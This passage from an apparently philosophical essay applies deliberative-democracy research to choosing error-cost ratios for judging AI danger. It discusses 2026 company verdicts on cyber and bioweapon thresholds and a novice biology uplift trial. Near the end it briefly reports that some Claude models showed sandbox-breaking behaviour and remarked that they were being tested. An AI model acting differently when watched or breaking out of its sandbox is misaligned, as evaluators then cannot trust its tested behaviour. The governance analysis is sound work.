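The changes in opinion also fade. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed the Dallas participants for about a year. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen back to 4.01 by July 2020, reversing about 70% of the change. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. Once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the long-term effect on policy views seemed to disappear.

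A year later, the participants still voted differently from the control group, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement. This gives some support to Mattarollo's Deweyan complaint that imagined deliberation leaves out what people gain by taking part.

Fishkin and colleagues expect people's opinions to drift back after a deliberative poll, when they return to their usual friends and news. They do not think this undermines the poll as a way of consulting the public, because its purpose is to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh. But suppose a panel's median error-cost ratio falls from 40 to 10 during a weekend and is back at 35 ten months later. The probability above which the panel would count a system as dangerous is then 0.024 before the weekend, 0.091 at the end of it and 0.028 ten months later. A system with a 0.05 probability of being dangerous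 would therefore count as dangerous, then safe, then dangerous again.

Kitcher would presumably prefer the ratio of 10, because the panel chose it when its members knew most. That is reasonable if they later forgot what they had learned, but less so if they had since heard a good argument that nobody raised at the event. For America in One Room, an unusually bitter election campaign came between the surveys, and the scores alone do not show how much of the reversal was due to forgetting.

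However stable an opinion is, its movement does not show whether it has come closer to the ideal. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, make this point precisely. They define a person's *full-consideration attitude* as the one she would hold after unlimited information and reflection. If attitudes run from 0 to 1, and A is her present attitude and A\* her full-consideration attitude, they measure how appropriate her present attitude is by

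1 − |A − A\*|.

Suppose someone's attitude moves from 0.8 to 0.6 over a weekend. If A\* is 0.5, the attitude's appropriateness rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but if A\* is 0.9, it falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Luskin and colleagues use A\* only as a concept and say that we never know its value. Larroulet Philippi doubts that mini-publics can predict the ideal result, and researchers who organise them agree that this result cannot be observed.

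Kitcher's ideal is even harder to reach than A\*, because A\* reflects a person's own values and interests, however selfish, while his deliberators must also be mutually engaged. There is some evidence that deliberation helps with this too. NORC, which recruited the participants, reports in *America in One Room* that Democrats' positive feelings towards Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14. Fishkin and colleagues had predicted such a change from older research on prejudice, which found that contact between hostile groups works best when they meet as equals, cooperate on a common task and have institutional support. But people can like their opponents more and still give their opponents' wishes much less weight than their own.

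### Whether separate groups reach the same result

The best way to test whether deliberation leads to a single answer would be to put one question to many independent panels. Some deliberative polls come close to this design. In 1996 three American electricity companies each held one on how to meet future demand, with 216, 230 and 232 participants. Two national polls on foreign policy followed in 2003, one face to face and one online. Luskin and colleagues include all five in their data, but they study how opinions change within small groups, so their results do not show whether the polls reached the same conclusions.

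Their results do bear on one reason to expect different answers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leans. If that were generally true, chance could decide the result. Two groups drawn from the same population might start with average attitudes of 0.45 and 0.55, only because of who happened to be in each group, and finish at 0.3 and 0.7.

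Luskin and colleagues tested whether discussion pushed groups towards extremes in 21 deliberative polls. Counting each small group's discussion of each issue as one case, they found that the group's average moved towards the nearer extreme in 45 per cent of 2,601 cases, slightly less often than expected by chance. In Tanzania, where the researchers had assigned people to groups at random, Sandefur and colleagues likewise found no sign that a group's initial majority pulled other members towards its view. Small chance differences in who belongs to each group therefore seem not to grow during these discussions. Two groups could still reach different views for other reasons, such as hearing different arguments.

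*Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) reports an experiment in which the same online juries were reconvened on similar cases, with the pseudonyms changed so that jurors did not realise they had already worked together. The juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research on social influence had suggested that they would be less so. This is reassuring for an agency that wants one panel to judge many systems, but it does not show that a different jury would have agreed.

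Panels on genetically modified food offer a rougher comparison across many events. In *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics*, Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues (2009) report that these panels almost always recommended more caution than governing elites favoured, even though they were set up in very different circumstances. The panels agreed that policy should be more cautious, which is much less than agreeing on a threshold.

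The panels' recommendations alone do not show that they used a higher error-cost ratio than the elites. Suppose officials think a crop has a 0.02 probability of being dangerous and use a ratio of 9. Their threshold is 0.1, so they approve it. A panel that rejects the crop may accept the officials' probability but use a ratio of 99, which gives a threshold of 0.01. Or it may use the officials' ratio but believe the probability of danger is 0.2. In the first case it disagrees with the officials about values, and in the second about facts. To find out which, organisers have to ask the panel for its probability and its ratio separately.

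Deliberation may also make it easier to combine people's answers, even when they still disagree. J-PAL reports that preferences in New Haven became more likely to be *single-peaked*, especially on the unfamiliar tax question. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be lined up so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Ruth, Samir and Tove had such preferences, so a majority could settle on the median ratio. The New Haven finding gives some reason to expect the same of real panels.

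### Who moves the group

If educated people dominate deliberation, as some critics expect, a group's average opinion should tend to move towards the opinions its more advantaged members held at the start. Luskin and colleagues tested this for men, people with above-median education, people with above-median income, and people with all three advantages. For each category, the group moved towards the advantaged members' starting position in 45 to 49 per cent of cases, and the average movements were tiny.

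The researchers point out that they measured changes in opinion, not inequality in the discussion. Their figures may not show a consultant talking over a farmer, or a talkative farmer leading his group. Averages across thousands of cases can also hide groups in which one person took control.

Their measure is also unsuited to detecting the tutors' influence. Suppose the highly educated half of a group starts at 0.6 on some scale and the other half at 0.4. If slanted materials lower everyone's opinion by 0.1, the group's average falls from 0.5 to 0.4, away from the educated members' starting point. This would count as the opposite of domination by the educated, although the people who wrote the materials had moved everybody. Since every participant in a poll normally receives the same briefing, comparing the groups within it cannot reveal the briefing's slant. Organisers could test for slant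 by randomly assigning briefings by different authors to different panels.

Sandefur and colleagues did something similar with the facilitators who led the Tanzanian groups. They recorded the facilitators' own views on gas policy, assigned them to groups at random, and found no association between those views and how participants' opinions changed. They contrast this with an earlier study of deliberation about oil money in São Tomé and Príncipe, in which Humphreys and colleagues found that the leaders largely determined the results. The Tanzanian facilitators were told to stay mostly passive, and their groups did not have to agree on anything. A panel that must agree on one error-cost ratio would lose that second protection against a leader's influence.

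Deliberation brought Tanzanians only partly into line with their country's elite. They came to share its opposition to cash payments, but they opposed fuel subsidies more strongly than the policy makers whom the researchers polled separately, and they supported publishing the gas contracts, which the government was resisting. The effects were much the same for richer and poorer participants and for those who knew more or less about politics, although officials had suggested in private that poor farmers could not deliberate meaningfully about gas policy. On this evidence, the claim that tutoring must give experts control is too strong. Tutors' influence seems to depend on how organisers run the event, and a careless or partisan organiser could easily do worse than these researchers did.

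### Group loyalty among informed people

Even a balanced briefing might fail if people use it to defend their own side. Fishkin and colleagues cite research by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that partisans argue against evidence they dislike and accept evidence they like without scrutiny. More information therefore gives partisans more material to defend their views, which may help explain why well-informed Americans still divide along party lines over global warming.

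The psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished reasoning to reach a favoured conclusion from reasoning to be accurate. People tend to aim for accuracy when they expect to justify their judgments to others or think their judgments will affect somebody. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll creates these conditions, because participants have to give reasons to people from the other party and work with them on questions for the experts. The parties moved closer together on 20 of the 26 polarised proposals. This fits the explanation but does not prove that participants had become more concerned with accuracy, because some may simply have heard the other side's case for the first time.

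The parties still differed widely after the weekend. Democrats rated commitment to the Paris climate agreement at about 9 out of 10 and Republicans at about 4.5. People can disagree honestly after learning the same facts, so the gap need not come from party loyalty. King and colleagues distinguish several kinds of disagreement that information will not remove. Some come from conflicting interests, as when a coal miner and a farmer whose fields are drying out disagree about emissions. Others come from worldviews so different that people disagree about what counts as evidence. King and colleagues are most interested in a further kind, in which sincere and informed people accept the same rules of evidence but weigh their values differently.

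A dispute about an error-cost ratio could be any of these kinds. One way to test for party loyalty would be to vary who seems to benefit. If panel members accept a ratio of 50 for a product made by a company linked to the other party, but only 5 when their own party's supporters make it, and nothing else differs, they are not applying a settled view about harm.

### Deliberation about AI, and with its help

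Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has also run forums on AI with technology companies. Such a forum can help to set a threshold only if participants face the trade-off between errors. America in One Room asked people how strongly they supported each proposal, and a similar question about AI might be whether companies should test their systems more thoroughly before release. Someone who answers 10 out of 10 may have a ratio of 5 or of 500. A more informative question would be how many harmless systems a regulator should be willing to reject in order to catch one dangerous system. The highest number a participant accepts is her ratio, provided she understands the consequences of each error and who would bear them.

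Organisers can also use AI to run the deliberation. Deliberation already works online. Five of the 21 polls that Luskin and colleagues studied took place online, and their group dynamics were almost identical to those of in-person meetings. In 2021, NORC helped hold an online forum on climate and energy with over 900 participants. Software that moderates or summarises discussions might allow far more people to take part.

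In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of one such system, the Habermas Machine. It uses language models to draft a common statement from the written opinions of a group's members, and revises the draft after they criticise it. This resembles the stage at which Kitcher's deliberators look for a list that everyone can accept as fair. But people may all accept a statement because it is vague. Ruth, Samir and Tove might all endorse the sentence "Regulators should be very careful with systems that could kill people", although their thresholds are far apart. Their agreement on that sentence would not necessarily mean that the system had found a ratio they would all accept.

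An AI mediator may also act as a tutor, since it chooses which considerations to put in the draft and how to phrase them. As the Tanzanian experiment suggests, researchers could check this by randomly assigning groups to mediators with different leanings and seeing whether the groups' views diverge. Human facilitators tend to differ in their biases, but if a single model mediates every group, any bias it has will affect all the groups alike, and comparing them will not reveal it.

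A more radical proposal is to replace the citizens with a language model, prompted to answer as people of various backgrounds would and then to simulate their discussion. This would be cheap, and it might seem to avoid the problem that most of the people in Kitcher's ideal conversation cannot attend. Researchers could test the simulation by asking it to predict, before a real panel meets, which opinions will change and by how much. A good simulation of the Tanzanian poll would have had to predict that deliberation would turn people against cash payments without changing their wish to spend the money. The test would have to use results that were not in the model's training data, since otherwise the model might only be repeating them.

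If a simulation passes such tests and predicts that a panel would choose a ratio of 20, an agency has a reasonable estimate of what a real panel would choose, but not of what Kitcher's deliberators would choose. If the simulated people belong to the twenty-third century, the agency lacks even the first estimate, because there is no real panel to compare them with. It could still use the simulated discussion to look for objections its staff had missed, and then present those objections to a panel of living people.

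## Setting the level of caution in judgments of AI danger

AI companies already judge danger on incomplete evidence. Before they release a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, often for only a few weeks, and choose safeguards based on the results. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish their verdicts with some of the evidence. In the verdicts below, the companies don't state how bad it would be to miss a real danger compared with raising a false alarm, but each verdict implies something about that comparison.

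### Two companies' verdicts in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Critical is the level above High in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous abilities. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

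The evidence came from a few days of tests and from expert assessments. OpenAI tightened its security, monitored Astra's actions and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had indeed reached Critical. In the meantime, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI also judged its safeguards good enough to release the model soon, with the most advanced cyber abilities open only to a small group of testers.

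Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain known weapons and use them. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In its 2026 system card (a published report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had said the same of Mythos 5 in June, but called the judgment about CB-2 much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic again judged CB-2 not reached in its November card for Mythos 5.2.

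"Cannot rule out" suggests a low probability threshold, and "does not cross" may suggest a higher one. An evaluator who assumes a model has a dangerous ability unless the probability is below 0.05 has an implied ratio of 19, while one who assumes it only when it is more likely than not has an implied ratio of 1.

The wording doesn't show that OpenAI is the more cautious company. Its probability for Astra may have been 0.6 in August, while Anthropic's for CB-2 may have been 0.01. The verdicts also led to different actions. Suppose a missed danger does 100 units of harm. If a false alarm leads to a short pause that does 2 units of harm, the ratio is 50 and the threshold is about 0.02. If it keeps a useful model off the market for a year and does 25 units of harm, the ratio is 4 and the threshold is 0.2. A company could use both thresholds without changing its values.

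Anthropic has used the more cautious wording. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company said it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that required its ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them. According to *Section 2*, a summary of a later card, the version of its safety policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

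The company has also reworded CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier description concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new one, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a change of definition can reverse a verdict even if nobody's values change. Suppose a model has a 0.3 probability of meeting the looser description and a 0.05 probability of meeting the stricter one. With a ratio of 9, the threshold is 0.1, so the model counts as dangerous only under the looser description. However, an ability that meets the stricter description would probably do more harm, so the ratio should be higher. At a ratio of 30, the threshold falls to 0.032, and the model counts as dangerous under the stricter description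 as well.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

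The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) succeeded in all three, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without AI.

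A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that AI is safe. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would have missed such an effect about 64 per cent of the time. A test at the usual 5 per cent level raises a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time when AI makes no difference. Rudner's point about significance levels applies here, since an evaluator who waits for a significant result has accepted a much higher chance of missing a danger of this size than of raising a false alarm.

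The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised after the trial, and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They describe this benefit as modest. Whether it is also dangerous depends on the error-cost ratio, as some illustrative arithmetic shows.

This calculation assumes that the uncertainty follows a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.301 and 0.963. Their midpoint is 0.331, and a 95 per cent interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 1.264/3.92, or 0.323. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the midpoint, so the probability of a value above 2 is about 13 per cent. As a check, the same curve gives an 85 per cent probability that AI helps at all, close to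 the 85.5 per cent that Hong and colleagues report.

If "dangerous" means that a model at least doubles a novice's chance of success, p is 0.13, and the verdict is "dangerous" for anyone whose ratio exceeds 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. Other definitions give very different results.

| Increase in success that counts as dangerous | Probability | Verdict is "dangerous" if the ratio exceeds |
|---|---|---|
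| Any increase | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 1.4 |
| Twofold | 0.13 | 6.7 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.035 | 28 |
| Threefold | 0.009 | 110 |

The last two rows are less reliable because they depend on the far end of an assumed curve. A sensible person also wouldn't use one ratio for the whole table, because missing a threefold increase is worse than missing a small one.

The verdict also depends on the choice of outcome. For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gives an increase of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The probability of a twofold increase falls to about 0.074, and the ratio needed for a verdict of "dangerous" rises to about 12.5. Someone with a ratio of 10 would therefore call the models dangerous on the earlier estimate but safe on this one.

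An attack would also require much more than laboratory skill. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified the DNA work. To set the ratio, someone has to estimate how often greater skill would lead to harm. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of a million units and a false alarm a loss of 10. If missing a twofold increase in skill adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack, the expected loss is 100 units and the ratio is 10. If it adds a 1 in 100,000 chance, the ratio is 1. Two people who disagree about the verdict may therefore share the same values but disagree about how likely greater skill is to lead to an attack.

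Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. An evaluator who thought a late-2026 model had a 0.3 probability of doubling novices' success would need a ratio of only 2.3 to call it dangerous.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Companies make most of these choices themselves, even in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced models to manage systemic risks, and they can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the code's safety chapter, as they explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

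The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* leaves each company to define its own tiers of risk and its own criteria for accepting it. The company must add an "appropriate" safety margin, may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable, and must justify that judgment to the EU's AI Office before release. But the chapter fixes no probability, ratio or size of margin, and an estimate of risk may be as loose as "moderate" or "critical". The preamble endorses both the precautionary principle and safeguards that do not unduly reduce useful biomedical abilities. It therefore addresses both too little caution and too much, but gives no way to weigh one against the other.

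The code gives the public very little say. Companies may interview lay people or consult communities when they gather background information, but these are optional methods on a list that also includes web searches. A company must state whether outsiders influence its decision to proceed, but it can meet that requirement by answering "no".

Company frameworks leave even more to the company, which writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can revise both. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. In November, HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported on an article in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the public is entitled to know the company's thinking, actions and policy recommendations. This right to information does not give citizens a vote on the ratio.

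President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or test method, and that the companies will meet to set standards among themselves.

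An auditor checks that a company's controls work as intended. If a company intends to act whenever the probability of danger passes 0.3, an auditor can confirm that it does so without asking whether 0.03 would be a better threshold. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes a June 2026 order under which the government can also review models before release, but this review is voluntary too.

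Members of the public may be able to give their views to the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whom Trump asked in October to write a report within 120 days. Crowell & Moring note that it will consult consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations, as well as the companies. Those groups could tell the officials how they weigh the two errors, but nobody has promised to use their answer to set a threshold. Nobody has promised to use the views expressed at universities' public forums on AI with companies that way either.

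### What the ideal excludes and what it leaves open

Kitcher's ideal is most useful against a company that counts only its own losses. Suppose that if a company released a model that doubles novices' success, it would lose 30 units through lawsuits and lost trade, and everyone else would lose 970. If it restricted a harmless model, it would lose 10 units and its users would lose 10. Counting only its own losses, the company gets a ratio of 30/10, or 3, so with the trial's probability of 0.13 it would judge the model safe. If everyone's losses count, the ratio is 1,000/20, or 50, and the model is dangerous. A threshold based on the company's ratio fails the ruling-out test, because its defenders would have to tell nearly all the potential victims that their losses do not matter.

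The ideal also excludes caution that ignores the people harmed by false alarms. When Anthropic's filters for its public model Fable block a biology request, a less capable model answers instead. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut these blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false alarms. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in November the company announced a further fall of about 40 per cent between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. In cybersecurity, a false alarm can leave people exposed. OpenAI concedes that its extra checks will sometimes stop legitimate defensive work, and an engineer at Mozilla credits successive Claude models with helping to make the Firefox browser more secure.

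A company can block fewer requests without changing its ratio if it builds a better filter. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 biology requests are dangerous, and an old filter blocks 1,000 requests and catches 9 of the 10. A new filter blocks 600. If it still catches 9, it is better whatever the ratio. If it catches 8, it misses one more danger but avoids 399 false alarms, which is an improvement only if a missed danger is less than 399 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic says that its new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Mutually engaged deliberators would want to see the counts of both missed dangers and false alarms.

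They would ask for other reasons too. A company should state its probability separately from its ratio, and should say before testing which result would count as dangerous. If it changes that definition, it should show what the verdict would have been under the old one. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but complains that nobody knows what score would have reversed the verdict. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A reader who accepts these figures still cannot tell how close the model came to the threshold.

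Once a company has given such reasons, the ideal often cannot decide between two ratios. Someone with a ratio of 5 might argue that faster medical research will save more people than a modest increase in novices' skill will endanger. Someone with a ratio of 20 might reply that a laboratory accident can be contained but an epidemic may not be. Both have considered everyone, but only the second would call the models in the trial dangerous. Deliberators might even reject expected cost as the right measure. By that measure, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is exactly as bad as one certain death, but many people think the small chance of a million deaths is worse.

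If another company will soon release a similar model, restricting this one prevents less harm. The extra harm from missing a danger might then fall from 1,000 units to 200, and the ratio from 50 to 10. This reasoning may be correct, but every company can use it as an excuse. The ideal deliberators would presumably restrict all such models together, so their decision does not settle how a single company should act while its rivals refuse to restrict theirs.

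### Tutoring citizens about AI

A panel that set a ratio for AI would need to learn about the dangers, and some of the facts could help an attacker. Citizens should not study the steps by which a model improves a pathogen, and they do not need to. To set a ratio, they have to understand how many people an attack might kill, how often anyone might attempt one, and what researchers lose when a filter blocks them. The dangerous details matter mostly for estimating the probability, which Kitcher leaves to experts. Hong and colleagues found a way to study even the probability in public. Their participants made a harmless virus that researchers use to deliver genes, and an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security approved publication.

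Secrecy does more damage to trust in the probability. If experts announce a figure of 0.02 but cannot reveal the test results behind it, citizens must take their word for it. Citizens could instead rely on outsiders with security clearance who examine everything and publish only their conclusions. A LessWrong post on Mythos 5.1, *Review of the CB risk determination*, recommends this arrangement and cites a report by the organisation SecureBio as a model.

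The same review shows how much depends on evidence the developer holds. The reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. But they estimate that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the decisive exercises, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. In an automated test, human participants had perhaps 2 to 10 times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is. The reviewers found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its conclusion about chemical and biological risks, although it had done so for some other risks.

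Developers can also be mistaken about their own safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin 2026) describes how filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this itself and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September the company announced it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Without the records, a citizen cannot tell whether the company caught a danger in that case or raised a false alarm.

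A panel that strictly applied Kitcher's rule against experts with a stake would lose the people who know the models best. It could instead let developers supply the data and have others interpret it, but the data might still be misleading. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 produced more remarks suggesting that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave in ordinary use.

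Independent tutors also disagree. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated in November that AI speeds up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. thezvi argues that this estimate undermines Anthropic's confident verdict that Mythos 5.2 falls below its threshold for automating research, although METR's figure was for a closely related internal model. Kitcher's deliberators would hear both sides and their track records. The track record from the laboratory trial is short. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it, far above the actual 5.2 and 6.6 per cent. This one error does not show that the same people will exaggerate the dangers of the next model.

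A panel need not settle every dispute between its tutors. If one tutor puts the probability of danger at 0.05 and another at 0.3, a panel with a ratio of 50 will reach the verdict "dangerous" either way, because both estimates exceed its threshold of 0.02. With a ratio of 9, the threshold is 0.1, which falls between the two estimates, so the panel would have to decide whom to believe or wait for more tests.

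A harder problem is that a mistake could harm people in every country, and a panel in one country cannot represent them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how the United Nations gathered all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026 to discuss AI governance. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* draws on a report that finds policymakers in very different political systems worried about the same four dangers. But countries that agree on the dangers may still disagree on the ratio. A country with few hospitals would suffer more from an epidemic, and one whose scientists cannot afford the best models would lose less from a block. Citizens of such countries might reasonably want a ratio of 200 where Americans want 20. Panels in several countries could at least reveal these differences, even if no one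 has the authority to combine their answers.

Companies may also have little time to decide. OpenAI reached its August conclusion about Astra overnight, after a few days of tests, and no one can recruit and brief a panel that fast. But a panel could set ratios in advance, one for a temporary pause and another for withholding a release, and experts could supply the probability when a new model arrives. The ratios would need revision if a model showed a kind of danger the panel had not considered. Companies can also delay their work to allow time for deliberation. In November, according to HuffPost Greece, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei described this as a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. A panel recruited in advance could meet in that time.

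### Publishing verdicts for several ratios

An evaluator could avoid choosing a ratio by publishing the verdict for each of several ratios. If danger is defined as a twofold increase, the verdicts for the novice trial would be as follows, using the same illustrative probabilities as before:

| Error-cost ratio | Threshold | Typical task (probability 0.13) | Three core tasks (probability 0.074) |
|---|---|---|---|
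| 1 | 0.5 | Safe | Safe |
| 5 | 0.17 | Safe | Safe |
| 10 | 0.09 | Dangerous | Safe |
| 20 | 0.05 | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| 100 | 0.01 | Dangerous | Dangerous |

This takes an afternoon once the tests are complete, and nobody has to guess what ideal deliberators would want. Readers with different values can use the same table to see which of their disagreements affect the verdict. People with ratios of 20 and 100 need not argue because they reach the same verdict, but those with ratios of 5 and 20 have found where they differ. The evaluators also have less opportunity to present their own values as findings.

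Whoever draws up the table still has to make some choices. If the table stopped at a ratio of 5, every verdict would be "safe". Defining danger as a 1.5-fold increase would make nearly every verdict "dangerous". The probabilities could also be wrong, and the error would affect every row.

More importantly, a company has to either release the model or hold it back, and its decision commits everyone to one row of the table. Schroeder's cautious gardener could ignore a study that declared a pesticide safe and leave her own plants unsprayed, but nobody can opt out of an epidemic this way. A company that publishes the whole table and then releases the model without comment has either chosen a ratio below 6.7 on the first estimate or decided that the second estimate is better, and the public cannot tell which.

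Kitcher's ideal can help by removing rows. Suppose the objection to counting only a company's own losses, and others like it, rule out every ratio below 8. On the typical-task estimate, every remaining row then gives the verdict "dangerous", which settles the dispute. On the core-task estimate, ratios of 10 and 20 still give different verdicts, so somebody, perhaps a regulator, a legislature or a panel of citizens, must choose between them. If a company chooses, it can at least name its row and defend it to the people at risk, who can then check whether it uses the same row for its next model.
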